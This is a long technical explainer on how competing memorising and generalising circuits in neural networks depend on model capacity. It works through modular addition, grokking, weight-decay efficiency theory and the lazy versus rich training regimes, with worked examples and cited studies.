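# How a model's capacity decides which of several competing circuits it learns

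## Background: competing circuits, capacity and mechanism switches

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these parameters until the function reproduces a set of examples. Many settings of the parameters usually fit the examples equally well. Some differ only trivially, but others implement different algorithms. For example, one network may store the answers it has seen, while another with the same score on the examples computes them from a rule.

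According to one hypothesis, the different algorithms a network could learn for a task develop in it at the same time and compete for its parameters, and the network's size determines which one it ends up using. If so, what researchers learn by analyzing the internals of a small model may not hold for a larger one, even where the two models give the same answers.

### A task small enough to check completely

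Most of the evidence comes from one toy problem, modular addition, which adds two whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and keeps the remainder after division by p. Clock hours work this way with p = 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. Researchers often pick p = 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, few enough to test a network on every question left out of its training.

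The network is not told that its inputs are numbers. In experiments of this kind, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022, *Grokking*) gave each number its own arbitrary symbol. The training set was the filled-in cells of a table of these symbols, and the network had to fill in the rest. It could learn about the symbol for 7 only from the equations containing that symbol.

Take p = 5, which gives 25 possible pairs. Suppose the training set has fifteen of them, including 3 + 3 = 1, 4 + 4 = 3 and 3 + 1 = 4, but has neither 3 + 4 nor 4 + 3. A lookup table with one entry per training pair gets all fifteen right, but it has no entry for 3 + 4, and a blind guess is right one time in five. The rule "add, then subtract 5 if the total is 5 or more" also gets all fifteen right, and it correctly gives 2 for 3 + 4. The table and the rule have the same training accuracy, but accuracy on the held-out pairs can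 distinguish them. A network that in effect stores the table has a memorising circuit, and one that computes the rule has a generalising circuit.

### Adding with angles

The generalising circuits in trained networks differ from the schoolbook rule. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs for p = 113. (A transformer, the architecture behind language models, uses attention to move information between positions in the input and layers of neurons to transform it.) They then worked out from the model's weights that it added using trigonometry.

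Take a whole number k, the frequency, and let w = 2πk/p. The embedding, which is the network's input layer, turns a into the point on a circle at angle wa, in the form of two numbers, cos(wa) and sin(wa). It does the same for b. Attention and the neurons then combine the two points by the identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

which amounts to adding the angles. The remainder takes care of itself, since a full turn brings an angle back to where it started. Finally the network scores each candidate answer c with

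cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

This last step is only a weighted sum of two numbers the network already has. The score is 1 when c is the right answer and lower for every other c. The network runs the procedure at several frequencies and adds up the scores.

An example is 3 + 4 with p = 5. At k = 1, each unit is a fifth of a turn, or 72°, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. These angles add up to 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°, the angle for 2. The scores are as follows.

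| Candidate c | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

With p = 5, one frequency picks the right answer by a margin of 0.69. Adding a second widens the margin to 2.5, because the wrong answers that score highest are different for each frequency. Extra frequencies matter a great deal when p = 113, because a single frequency gives a margin of only about 0.0015. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) proved that the number of randomly chosen frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only logarithmically with the modulus, so a few are enough.

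The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used five frequencies. A weighted sum of cosines at those frequencies explains 95% of the variance in its output scores. Removing any one of the five from the outputs makes the predictions clearly worse, while removing everything except the five makes the predictions slightly better.

### Logits, loss, circuits

The scores in the table are logits. A classifier produces one logit per candidate answer, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer, averaged over the examples. It can keep falling after accuracy reaches 100%, because larger logits mean more confident answers, so training keeps increasing them.

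Weight decay pushes the other way. It penalises the parameter norm, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared parameters. As Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) write it in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, training minimises

cross-entropy loss + α × ½ × (parameter norm)²

where the constant α sets the strength of the penalty.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defined a circuit as a "computational subgraph of a neural network", meaning a set of features, which are directions in the activity of a layer's neurons, and the weighted connections between them. Its examples were parts of an image classifier, such as the part that detects curves. Varma and colleagues use the word only for mechanisms that run from inputs to logits. Competition makes most sense in this narrower meaning, because two such circuits in one network are two complete classifiers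 whose logits add together, and training can strengthen one while it weakens the other. A circuit is different from an algorithm, since many circuits can carry out the same algorithm, much as many programs can sort a list.

### Grokking

Power and colleagues trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. Its training accuracy was nearly perfect in under a thousand steps. Accuracy on the held-out half barely changed until about 100,000 steps and caught up only near a million. They named this late jump grokking.

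This is odd by the usual standards of machine learning, because the network already had its training examples right and had nothing obvious left to learn. On the competing-circuits reading, a memorising circuit forms quickly and a generalising circuit slowly displaces it. Weight decay is the leading candidate explanation for this displacement. Power and colleagues found that, on the related task of composing permutations, weight decay more than halved the number of examples a network needed, compared with most other changes to training. Nanda and colleagues could not get their networks to grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. But weight decay can't be the full explanation, because the million-step run used none.

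### What can change when a mechanism switches

A mechanism switch is a change in the algorithm a network uses for a task. Researchers have looked for such switches across training time, dataset size and model size. Grokking is a switch over training time. For dataset size, Varma and colleagues proposed a critical size below which a network memorises rather than generalises. They also showed that a network that has already generalised goes back to memorising ("ungrokking") when they train it further on too few examples. To study model size, researchers compare what separate networks of different sizes learned instead of watching one network switch, so differences other than size can more easily affect the results.

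Greater capacity seems to help generalisation in one study and hinder it in another, but both results can be true because the studies measured different things. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, measured which solution models had reached by the end of training. They found that wider transformers need fewer examples to generalise (about 3,000 pairs at width 64, compared with 4,000 at width 32). Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured which solution models learn first, and found that small models generalise straight away while larger ones memorise first.

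"Capacity" can refer to three quantities that people often confuse. Width is the number of units in a layer, or in a transformer the length of the vector that represents each token. Parameter count is the total number of adjustable values. The third is how much a trained model can store, in bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured it by training transformers on random strings, which have no pattern to find, so anything the model gets right it must have memorised. Their one-layer model of width 32 had 80,400 parameters and held about 339,000 bits. At width 256 it had 1.33 million parameters and held 4.15 million bits. Eight times the width therefore came with about 17 times the parameters and 12 times the storage. Going from one layer to eight doubled the parameters while the width stayed at 32.

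The number of bits a model can memorise per parameter also varies. Morris and colleagues estimated roughly 3.6 for GPT-style models, while Song and Ye measured 0.785 for their own small transformers, which had to memorise only a label for each short input. By Song and Ye's formula, memorising half of the table for division modulo 113 takes about 43,000 bits, or about 55,000 parameters at their measured rate. Many models with estimated storage well above this requirement still generalised at once, without memorising first.

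### Switches that accuracy does not show

Accuracy on held-out data reveals grokking because a memorising circuit fails there, but it doesn't distinguish between two circuits that both generalise. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and compared only the runs that reached 100% validation accuracy. Some of those networks appeared to use the angle-adding method, which they called the Clock. Others appeared to average the two points on the circle and work from the midpoint, a method they called the Pizza. Which method a network used depended on its width and on how much of its attention mechanism the experimenters left switched on.

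A silent switch is a change of mechanism, like this one, that leaves the reported accuracy and loss unchanged or smooth. Other measurements can still reveal the change. For example, the Pizza method produces weaker logits for pairs that lie nearly opposite each other on the circle, a difference that is visible in individual logits but not in accuracy. A switch can also be silent during training. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the trigonometric circuit formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while training loss and test loss both stayed flat. Accuracy jumped afterwards, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution.

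### The hypothesis, and how it could fail

The hypothesis, in falsifiable form, is that training can produce at least two circuits for the task, and that increasing the model's capacity, with everything else fixed, changes which of them produces the answers.

Increasing a model's capacity cannot make it switch to a circuit that training never finds. Power and colleagues trained networks on the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97. The networks memorised their training data but did not generalise within the training budget, even when they trained on 95% of the table. This doesn't prove that a generalising circuit cannot be learned, since a longer run might have found one.

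A more common worry is that something other than capacity caused the switch. In the Clock and Pizza experiments, turning attention up or down changed the apparent algorithm at a fixed width of 128. Zhong and colleagues explain the effect of width in a similar way, because widening a network strengthens its linear layers relative to attention. If they are right, the balance between components is the cause, and width is one way of shifting it. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) showed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the trigonometric method is a special case of a general method for combining the elements of any finite group. Networks reliably learn the general method, but which versions of it they learn, and in what order, varies with the random seed. The training procedure also affects the circuit. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) evened out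 the size of the learning signal reaching each neuron, which spread the circuit from an effective 154 neurons to 254 in a layer of 256. The width, the data and the Fourier-based algorithm stayed the same, and test accuracy dropped by only about two percentage points.

The two mechanisms may really be one. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, looking at groups of neurons together instead of one at a time. In both networks, the inputs to the first layer of neurons formed the same flat disc. They conclude that both kinds of network run the same algorithm and that the Clock, as described, does not arise in practice. McCracken and colleagues go further and treat all the earlier accounts of modular addition as different implementations of one abstract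 procedure.

That is a serious objection to the best-known example of a silent switch, but the two networks still differ measurably. Zhong and colleagues scored how independent the correct answer's logit is of the distance between a and b, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their typical Pizza network scored 0.17, and the Clock scored 0.85. The dispute is over whether this difference counts as a different algorithm.

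The same problem arises in language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models of the open Pythia family, using common words for some extractions and rare words for others. The circuits contained different connections, but connections found with one set of words also worked on the others, and in every model but the smallest a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a control, they trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the same tests detected the difference. Comparisons of circuits across model sizes need similar tests, because a difference in connections is not by itself evidence of a mechanism switch.

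## Theory: weight decay and circuit efficiency

Varma and colleagues explain how weight decay could make a network switch circuits after it has memorised its training set. They call a circuit efficient if it needs little parameter norm to produce logits of a given size. Suppose two circuits produce identical logits on the training data, but the first has a norm of 20 and the second has a norm of 30. Their cross-entropy losses are equal, but the weight-decay penalty is proportional to the square of the norm, so it is 2.25 times as large for the second. Training can therefore keep lowering the total loss long after training accuracy is perfect, by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

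### Three ingredients

On this account, grokking requires both a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit that is more efficient but slower to learn.

Once the memorising circuit is in place, the cross-entropy loss keeps pushing every circuit's parameters up while weight decay pushes them down. A more efficient circuit produces larger logits per unit of parameter norm, so the two forces balance at a greater strength for that circuit. As the generalising circuit forms, it takes over producing large logits on the training data. The memorising circuit is then redundant on that data, and weight decay shrinks it. Because it had been harming predictions on new inputs, test accuracy rises as it shrinks.

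### Two lookup tables

To check that the three ingredients are enough, Varma and colleagues built a simulation with almost nothing else in it. Both circuits are fixed lookup tables over 113 possible answers. The generalising table gives the right answer a logit of 1 on every input. The memorising table does the same on training inputs but gives a wrong answer a logit of 1 on test inputs. The network's output is the weighted sum

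w_G × (generalising table) + w_M × (memorising table)

and gradient descent adjusts only the weights. At weight 1, the generalising circuit costs a norm of 1 and the memorising circuit a norm of 2.

Defining each weight as the product of two adjustable factors lets the circuits learn at different speeds, because the gradient on each factor is proportional to the other. One factor in each product starts at zero, so both weights start at zero. The other factor starts at 1 for the memorising circuit and at 0.005 for the generalising one. A weight's initial growth rate is proportional to the square of this nonzero factor, so w_G initially grows 40,000 times more slowly than w_M.

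With these settings the simulation groks. The memorising weight rises quickly at first, while test loss is high. Around step 2,500 the generalising weight becomes noticeable and then replaces most of the memorising weight, while the total norm falls. Raising the generalising circuit's norm from 1 to 4 makes it less efficient than the memorising circuit, and it never grows. Giving both circuits the same starting factor removes the delay, so test loss falls with training loss from the start. Without the generalising circuit, the network would have nothing to switch to, so that case needs no simulation.

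The simulation shows that these ingredients are sufficient, but not that real networks have them. Its designers set the efficiencies and speeds by hand, and Varma and colleagues don't explain why generalising circuits develop slowly. They do give an argument for why such circuits should be efficient.

### What one more example costs

When a training set grows from D to D + 1 examples, the best classifier that training with weight decay can produce should not, on average, become more efficient. If the classifier for D + 1 examples were more efficient, it would also have been the better choice for the original D examples, since it would fit them about as well at a lower norm.

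Adding a training example increases a circuit's norm only if the circuit gets that example wrong. A circuit that computes a + b modulo 113 already gets new pairs right, so its norm stays the same. A memorising circuit almost always gets a new pair wrong and needs additional norm to store it, so its efficiency falls as the training set grows.

Memorising three or four examples is presumably cheaper than building the whole trigonometric method. If so, the two costs must cross somewhere, provided that the task has enough possible inputs to reach the crossing. The crossing point is the critical dataset size. As a simplified illustration, suppose that each stored example adds the same amount c to the memorising circuit's squared norm, and write P_G for the generalising circuit's norm. Then

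squared norm of the memorising circuit = c × D

critical dataset size = P_G² / c

Real memorising circuits need not follow a straight line, but any steadily rising cost gives the same picture.

The strength of weight decay, α, does not appear in this formula. It multiplies the penalties on both circuits, so doubling it doubles both penalties without changing which is larger. The critical dataset size should therefore not depend on α, as long as α is above zero. Varma and colleagues confirmed this in their ungrokking experiments, where accuracy collapsed at nearly the same dataset size for every weight decay they tried.

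The prediction concerns where training ends up, but α strongly affects how long it takes to get there. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), with modulus 97, all ten runs generalised at each weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0, but they took about 12,700 steps at 0.1 and 2,100 at 1.0. No run generalised at 0.01 or below. That may only mean the runs were too short, because at 0.01 the squared norm had only fallen from 14,686 to 11,877. Weight decay can also be too strong, as only three of ten runs generalised at 2.0 and none did at 5.0. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, likewise found that a strong enough penalty makes even training accuracy collapse. The outcome can therefore be independent of α only between these extremes.

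### How weight decay divides the work

In Theorem D.4, Varma and colleagues address whether a more efficient circuit takes over completely or only gets the larger share. They answer this for an idealised network whose output is a weighted sum of fixed circuits.

The theorem needs a rule for what it costs to turn a circuit up. In a network of κ layers with ReLU units (which pass positive inputs through and replace negative ones with zero) and no bias terms, multiplying all the parameters by some factor multiplies the outputs by that factor to the power κ. So if a circuit has norm P at weight 1, running it at weight w takes a norm of w^(1/κ) × P. The theorem also allows penalties other than ordinary weight decay. It uses an L_q norm, which adds up the q-th powers of the parameters' sizes and takes the q-th root. Ordinary weight decay has q = 2. The total loss is then

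training loss + (α/q) × Σ (w_i^(1/κ) × P_i)^q

The key assumption is that all the circuits produce exactly the same logits on the training data, for wrong answers as well as right ones. Given that, any set of non-negative weights that minimises the loss satisfies the following:

- If κ ≥ q, every circuit except the most efficient has weight zero.
- If κ < q, each circuit's weight is proportional to P^(−qκ/(q−κ)).

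Because the circuits are assumed to be interchangeable on the training data, the training loss depends only on their total weight, and the proof only needs to find the division of that total with the smallest weight decay penalty. For q = 2, adding a little weight to a circuit raises the penalty by (α/κ) × w^(2/κ − 1) × P² per unit of weight. If κ is below 2, this rate rises with w, so the penalty is smallest when the rate is the same for every circuit. Solving for w gives the formula above, with α cancelling out. If κ is above 2, the rate falls as w grows, so the penalty is smallest when one circuit has all the weight. If κ = 2, the rate doesn't depend on w, and the circuit with the lowest norm gets all the weight.

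With q = 2 and κ = 1.2, the exponent is −3, so circuits with norms 1 and 2 get weights in the ratio 8 to 1. The simulation that grokked used these norms and this κ, so its memorising circuit should settle at a ninth of the total and not vanish. The better circuit's share when the norms are closer is as follows.

| Norms of the two circuits | κ = 1.2 | κ = 1.9 | κ ≥ 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 89% | over 99.9% | 100% |
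| 1 and 1.1 | 57% | 97% | 100% |
| 1 and 1.01 | 51% | 59% | 100% |

The value of κ determines whether the generalising circuit replaces the memorising circuit gradually or abruptly. Suppose the training set grows slowly, so that the generalising circuit's norm is 10% larger than the memorising circuit's at first, and the memorising circuit's norm is 10% larger by the end. At κ = 1.2, the generalising circuit's share rises from about 43% to 57%. At κ = 1.9, it rises from 3% to 97%, and at κ ≥ 2, it jumps from 0% to 100% as soon as the generalising circuit's norm becomes the smaller of the two.

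Test accuracy can jump even when the weights change gradually. In the two-table simulation, every test input flips from wrong to right at the moment w_G overtakes w_M. The theorem also applies when both circuits generalise. The weights could then shift from one circuit to the other, gradually or all at once, in a silent switch that leaves test accuracy at 100% throughout.

The value of κ for a real network is hard to determine. Taken literally, the layer-counting rule gives κ ≥ 2 for every bias-free ReLU network with two or more layers, so mixtures should never survive in one. Yet Varma and colleagues trained transformers that settled at middling test accuracy (semi-grokking), which looks like a mixture. A transformer isn't a plain stack of ReLU layers, so its effective κ might be lower. The identical-logits assumption might also fail. If two circuits compensate for each other's weaknesses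 on the training data, keeping both can lower the loss at any κ. The theorem doesn't settle which explanation is right, and it describes only the minimum of the loss, not whether or when training reaches it. Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size an oversimplified concept because the network's starting point affects which circuits training finds.

### Grokking without weight decay

Some networks grok without weight decay, which should not happen if weight decay is what makes efficiency matter. The million-step run of Power and colleagues used none, and *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) cites a two-layer model by Gromov (2023) that groks modular arithmetic with no explicit regularisation.

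Grokking can happen without weight decay. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation, but they take it to mean that the explanation is incomplete rather than wrong. They conjecture that something else in training also favours efficient circuits, and that the speed of the switch to those circuits depends on the sum of the two effects. This would fit the observation that grokking gets slower as weight decay shrinks but still happens at zero.

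A plausible explanation for the second effect is that gradient descent, as Lyu and colleagues point out, can drift toward larger margins even without a penalty on the weights. A network's margin on an example is the correct answer's logit minus the largest wrong logit. Its normalised margin, the smallest margin on the training set after rescaling the parameters to norm 1, is a more exact measure of efficiency. Without weight decay, their networks still eventually learned modular addition perfectly, but test accuracy no longer rose sharply. A rival explanation attributes the delay to features that are slow to start changing, and it doesn't require weight decay either.

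Penalties on norms other than the usual Euclidean one can also produce grokking. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) trained a network on addition modulo 97 and observed grokking with either a penalty that favours sparse weights (the L1 norm) or one that favours low-rank weight matrices (the nuclear norm). With the L1 penalty, the Euclidean norm rose while the network generalised. They also proved, under certain conditions on the loss, that the grokking delay scales as 1/(learning rate × penalty strength) when the penalty favours a solution that generalises.

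This broadens the account more than it refutes it. A circuit's efficiency depends on what training penalises, so no single number can rank circuits by efficiency under every training method. Theorem D.4 already covers the L1 case, where q = 1 and κ = 1.2 is therefore enough for the most efficient circuit to be the only one used. In deep linear networks, Notsawo and colleagues found that extra layers alone can create a preference for sparse or low-rank solutions, so changing the depth can make a network grok or stop it from grokking with no explicit penalty. Depth is one form of capacity that can change which circuit is most efficient.

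An efficient circuit also does not necessarily generalise. Lyu and colleagues proved that certain networks with large initial weights and small weight decay first settle near one kind of solution, then move sharply toward another that meets the first-order conditions for minimising the norm. They then constructed a classification problem in which the early solution generalised and the small-norm solution did not. Test accuracy reached 100% and later fell to nearly 50%, a drop they call misgrokking. Researchers therefore have to show for each task that the generalising circuit is the efficient one.

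### Does the norm have to fall?

In the simulation, switching to the more efficient circuit lowers the total norm, and the same usually happens in real networks trained with weight decay. Researchers disagree about whether the falling norm causes generalisation. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) suggests that generalisation may instead allow the norm to fall, because the network can reduce its norm without losing accuracy only once it has found a general solution. In the paper's experiments, networks generalised quickly on every random seed when their parameters were periodically rescaled to their original norm. The paper attributes grokking to the effective learning rate, meaning the size of each update relative to the size of the parameters.

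Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested this by holding the norm fixed. They trained a small network on addition modulo 59, measured its norm at the point where it normally generalises, then retrained it with the norm clamped at a chosen multiple of that value. The network generalised at every setting but took longer at larger norms, with a median of 1,492 steps at 0.85 times the usual norm, 4,077 at the usual norm and 27,925 at 1.3 times. Changes in the effective learning rate can't account for much of this difference. The largest norm was only about 1.5 times the smallest, and even an eightfold increase in the learning rate shortened the wait by a factor of about three at most.

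So a network can generalise without its norm falling. The efficiency account may still hold, because with the total norm fixed, the network can lower its cross-entropy loss by shifting norm from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one, which produces larger logits for the same norm. Clamping the norm at a higher value makes the logits larger and the remaining loss smaller, which could plausibly slow this shift, though Truong and colleagues did not measure the circuits directly. In a comparison of runs with matched norms, *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) found that a drop in the entropy of the network's internal representations, not a change in norm, signalled that generalisation was about to occur.

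The clamp had much less effect in a transformer with layer normalisation, which rescales the activity inside the network to a standard size. Clamping any one group of weights changed the wait by at most a factor of about two. Most weights in such a network can grow or shrink without changing the logits, so total parameter norm is a poor measure of a circuit's efficiency. Language models generally use this kind of normalisation.

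Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) challenge the theory more strongly in *When Data Falls Short*. They first trained a transformer on arithmetic modulo 113 until it generalised, then trained a second network on arithmetic modulo 107 to match the first one's output probabilities. The second network generalised from 20% of the pairs without weight decay, and its weight norm rose during training. Networks trained in the ordinary way failed to generalise. They conclude that generalisation is possible below the critical dataset size and that falling norms are not its primary cause.

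The conclusion about norms fits the other evidence, since without a penalty the norm can rise even while efficiency improves. The conclusion about the critical dataset size is weaker, because the ordinary networks that failed may have been above that size but not trained for long enough. They had about 2,290 examples (20% of the pairs modulo 107) and at most 30,000 iterations, whereas Varma and colleagues saw a network generalise from only 1,532 examples modulo 113 after some 18 million epochs. A trained network's output probabilities also contain information that the answers alone do not, so the number of pairs no longer measures how much data the second network had.

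### Where width would come in

The theory so far leaves out the size of the network. Varma and colleagues varied the data but used one architecture, with an embedding dimension of 128 and 512 neurons. To predict the effect of capacity from their account, we also need to know how each circuit's efficiency changes with width. In the simplified formula, critical dataset size = P_G²/c, widening the network could lower both P_G² and c. If both fall by the same proportion, the critical dataset size stays the same. If P_G² falls by a larger proportion, the wider network generalises from less data, and if c does, memorisation stays competitive on larger datasets.

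Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved in *Regularization Matters* that when weight decay is very weak, the parameters that minimise the total loss also have the largest possible normalised margin. They also proved that this largest margin never decreases as width grows, because a wide network can copy a narrow one exactly by setting its extra neurons' weights to zero, and so can do anything the narrow one can at the same norm. The same argument applies to both memorising and generalising circuits, so width makes neither less efficient, but the theorem does not establish which gains more.

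For modular addition there is an exact answer on one side. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) analyzed networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs. They proved that with at least 4(p − 1) neurons, the largest margin on the full addition table is

√(2/27) / (√p × (p − 1))

and that every network reaching it uses trigonometric features like those Nanda and colleagues found. Width is missing from the formula. For p = 113 the threshold is 448 neurons, and beyond it the best generalising circuit gets no more efficient however wide the network is.

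Past the threshold, the parameter norm that the generalising circuit needs is fixed, while the copying argument implies that the norm the memorising circuit needs can only stay the same or fall as width increases. The critical dataset size can therefore only stay the same or rise, so any further effect of width on efficiency would favour memorisation. Below the threshold, increasing width could favour either circuit.

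In their theory of model size, Huang and colleagues assume the opposite, that the critical dataset size falls as models grow. They base this on their experiments with transformers of width 32 to 64 and do not derive it. The two need not conflict, because those transformers may be small enough that their generalising circuits still gain from extra width. There is also reason to be cautious about the exact formula, because it applies to a norm that combines the neurons differently from ordinary weight decay. The best solution also uses all 56 available frequencies when p = 113, whereas the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five. In ordinary ReLU networks with standard weight decay, Morwani and colleagues found neurons that were nearly, but not exactly, single-frequency.

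*Why Do You Grok?* (2024) gives an upper bound on test error that depends on the network's width. For a given margin relative to parameter size, the bound's main term grows as width to the power 2/3, so doubling the width makes the bound about 1.6 times looser. A looser upper bound doesn't mean that wider networks have higher test error.

Width could also matter in ways that parameter norm doesn't measure. Varma and colleagues list other constraints on training, including the limited space in a network's activations and interference between circuits that share that space. A wider network would relax both constraints, and might do so more for one circuit than for another.

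The third ingredient is learning speed, which is not part of the critical dataset size. Song and Ye could predict memorisation time from the ratio of the dataset's complexity to the model's capacity, with larger models memorising faster. Width can therefore decide which circuit appears first without changing which is ultimately more efficient. Its effect on the total time to grok appears modest. In the fit reported by *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), doubling the width shortens that time by about 17%, whereas doubling the training data shortens it by about 76%.

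## Theory: lazy and feature-learning regimes as width grows

Width can also affect how much a network's hidden neurons change during training. In the lazy regime, they barely change, so the network fits the data using the random features it started with. On modular addition, those features are enough to memorise the training pairs but help little with new ones. In the feature-learning or rich regime, the hidden neurons adapt to the task, which is how trigonometric circuits can form.

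### How far a neuron moves

Take a network with one hidden layer of n neurons:

f(x) = s × Σ a_i φ(w_i · x)

Here w_i holds the incoming weights of neuron i, a_i is its output weight, φ is the activation function and s is a constant multiplier. Suppose the inputs, initial weights and initial error all have a size of about 1, regardless of width.

The gradient of the output with respect to w_i has size s, so a training step with learning rate η moves w_i by about ηs. This changes the neuron's contribution to the output by about ηs². All n neurons move in the direction that reduces the error, so their contributions add up and the output changes by about nηs². Correcting an error of size 1 therefore requires η ≈ 1/(ns²), and each neuron moves by about 1/(ns).

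| Multiplier s | Movement per neuron | At width 100 | At width 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/√n | 1/√n | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1/n | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A multiplier of 1/√n keeps the initial output about the same size as the width n grows, because n random terms of either sign add up to roughly √n. But training moves the terms in a coordinated way, so in a wide network tiny movements add up to a large change in the output. With a multiplier of 1/n, known as mean-field scaling, each neuron contributes so little that changing the output requires it to move by an amount that doesn't shrink as n grows, so the learning rate must grow in proportion to n.

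Maximal-update parameterisation extends this idea to deeper networks. It sets each layer's initial weights and learning rate so that the layer's features change by the same amount at any width. For a network with one hidden layer, it is equivalent to mean-field scaling.

So the parameterisation, not width itself, determines whether wide networks become lazy. Widening a network under 1/√n scaling also makes it lazier, and an experimenter could easily mistake the effect of laziness for an effect of capacity. Under mean-field or maximal-update scaling, training approaches a limit in which networks still learn features, so any two sufficiently wide networks should learn nearly the same ones. We can't tell from the limit how wide a network must be for this to hold, and narrow networks can still differ.

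### What fixed features can compute

If the weights w stay close to their starting values w₀, the network is approximately linear in them:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) acts as a fixed list of features for the input x. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the dot product of two such lists:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(w₀, x) · ∇f(w₀, x′)

The neural tangent kernel measures how strongly a training step on x′ changes the output for x. A lazy network trained with squared error in effect computes its output for a new input as a weighted sum of that input's kernel similarities to the training examples.

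This kind of similarity is misleading on modular addition. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, calculated a closely related kernel for an infinitely wide network whose neurons square their inputs. Up to a constant factor, the kernel assigns two questions a similarity of 12 if they are identical, 6 if they share a number in the same position, and 4 otherwise.

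In the earlier example of 3 + 4 modulo 5, the training pairs include 3 + 3 = 1, 3 + 1 = 4 and 4 + 4 = 3. Each has a similarity of 6 to the new question, and none has the right answer, 2, because changing only one of the numbers always changes the sum. The pair 4 + 3 has the right answer, but its similarity is only 4.

*Why Do You Grok?* proves a general limit for kernels that start out treating all the number symbols alike. Such a kernel learns the true addition table no more easily than a version with scrambled symbols, so to learn the true table it must be able to learn every scrambled version too. Unless it is trained on at least a constant fraction of the p² pairs, its expected squared error is at least half that of a network that always outputs zero. The proof does not extend to accuracy, since a network can have a large squared error and still give the right answer the highest score.

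Fixed features can still fit the training data if there are enough of them. The paper analyzes a version of the task in which a network with 3p weights per hidden neuron judges whether a + b = c for a given triple. If the network has fewer weights than training triples, its initial kernel cannot fit some sets of labels. When p = 113 and the network trains on 30% of the pairs, this happens below about 1,277 neurons. The kernel can fit any consistent labels once the number of neurons exceeds that scale by a constant and a logarithmic factor.

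Lazy memorisation therefore needs width. This may partly explain why small models can generalise without memorising first, but it can't be the full explanation, because Song and Ye saw immediate generalisation in models estimated to have ample storage.

Networks need far less data once their features can change. According to *Why Do You Grok?*, networks with nearly the largest possible margin relative to their largest weight generalise from about p^(5/3) pairs, ignoring logarithmic factors. As a fraction of the table, this approaches zero as p grows.

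### Grokking as delayed feature learning

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose that a network groks when it first fits its training data lazily and only later learns useful features. Their main example is a regression problem they could analyze mathematically, rather than modular addition. The inputs are random vectors with d components, and the target is half the square of the input's component along one hidden direction. The network has one hidden layer, with the output weights fixed at 1, and they trained it by plain gradient descent without weight decay.

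They multiplied the sum over neurons by γ/n, where γ is an adjustable output scale. By the calculation above, each neuron then moves by about 1/γ. Setting γ = √n gives the 1/√n scaling, and holding γ constant gives mean-field scaling. Changing γ at a fixed width therefore separates the effect of laziness from the effect of width.

Raising γ lengthened the delay between the fall in training loss and the fall in test loss, and lowering it removed the delay. Very lazy networks also ended with higher test loss.

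The alignment between the initial kernel and the task also affects the delay and the final test loss. The initial kernel in this example strongly favours linear functions, while the target is purely quadratic. Test loss therefore rose at first, as the network began by fitting the data with linear functions, and fell once the neurons turned toward the hidden direction. Making the initial kernel even worse at quadratic functions lengthened the delay but lowered the final test loss, because the network had to learn better features.

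Kumar and colleagues produced the same effect on random data by taking the labels from the kernel's eigenvectors, which are patterns ranked by how easily the initial network can fit them. The network generalised at once on the first pattern, grokked on the 70th and never generalised on the 100th.

Dataset size is the remaining control. A fixed kernel needs about d² examples to learn the quadratic target, but a network that learns features needs only about d. Grokking is possible when the dataset size falls between these amounts. In one set of runs, the network failed to generalise from 50 examples and grokked with 120. With 500, its test loss fell together with its training loss.

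Kumar and colleagues also trained a network with 100 hidden neurons on addition modulo 23, using 90% of the pairs and no weight decay. It grokked while its parameter norm rose.

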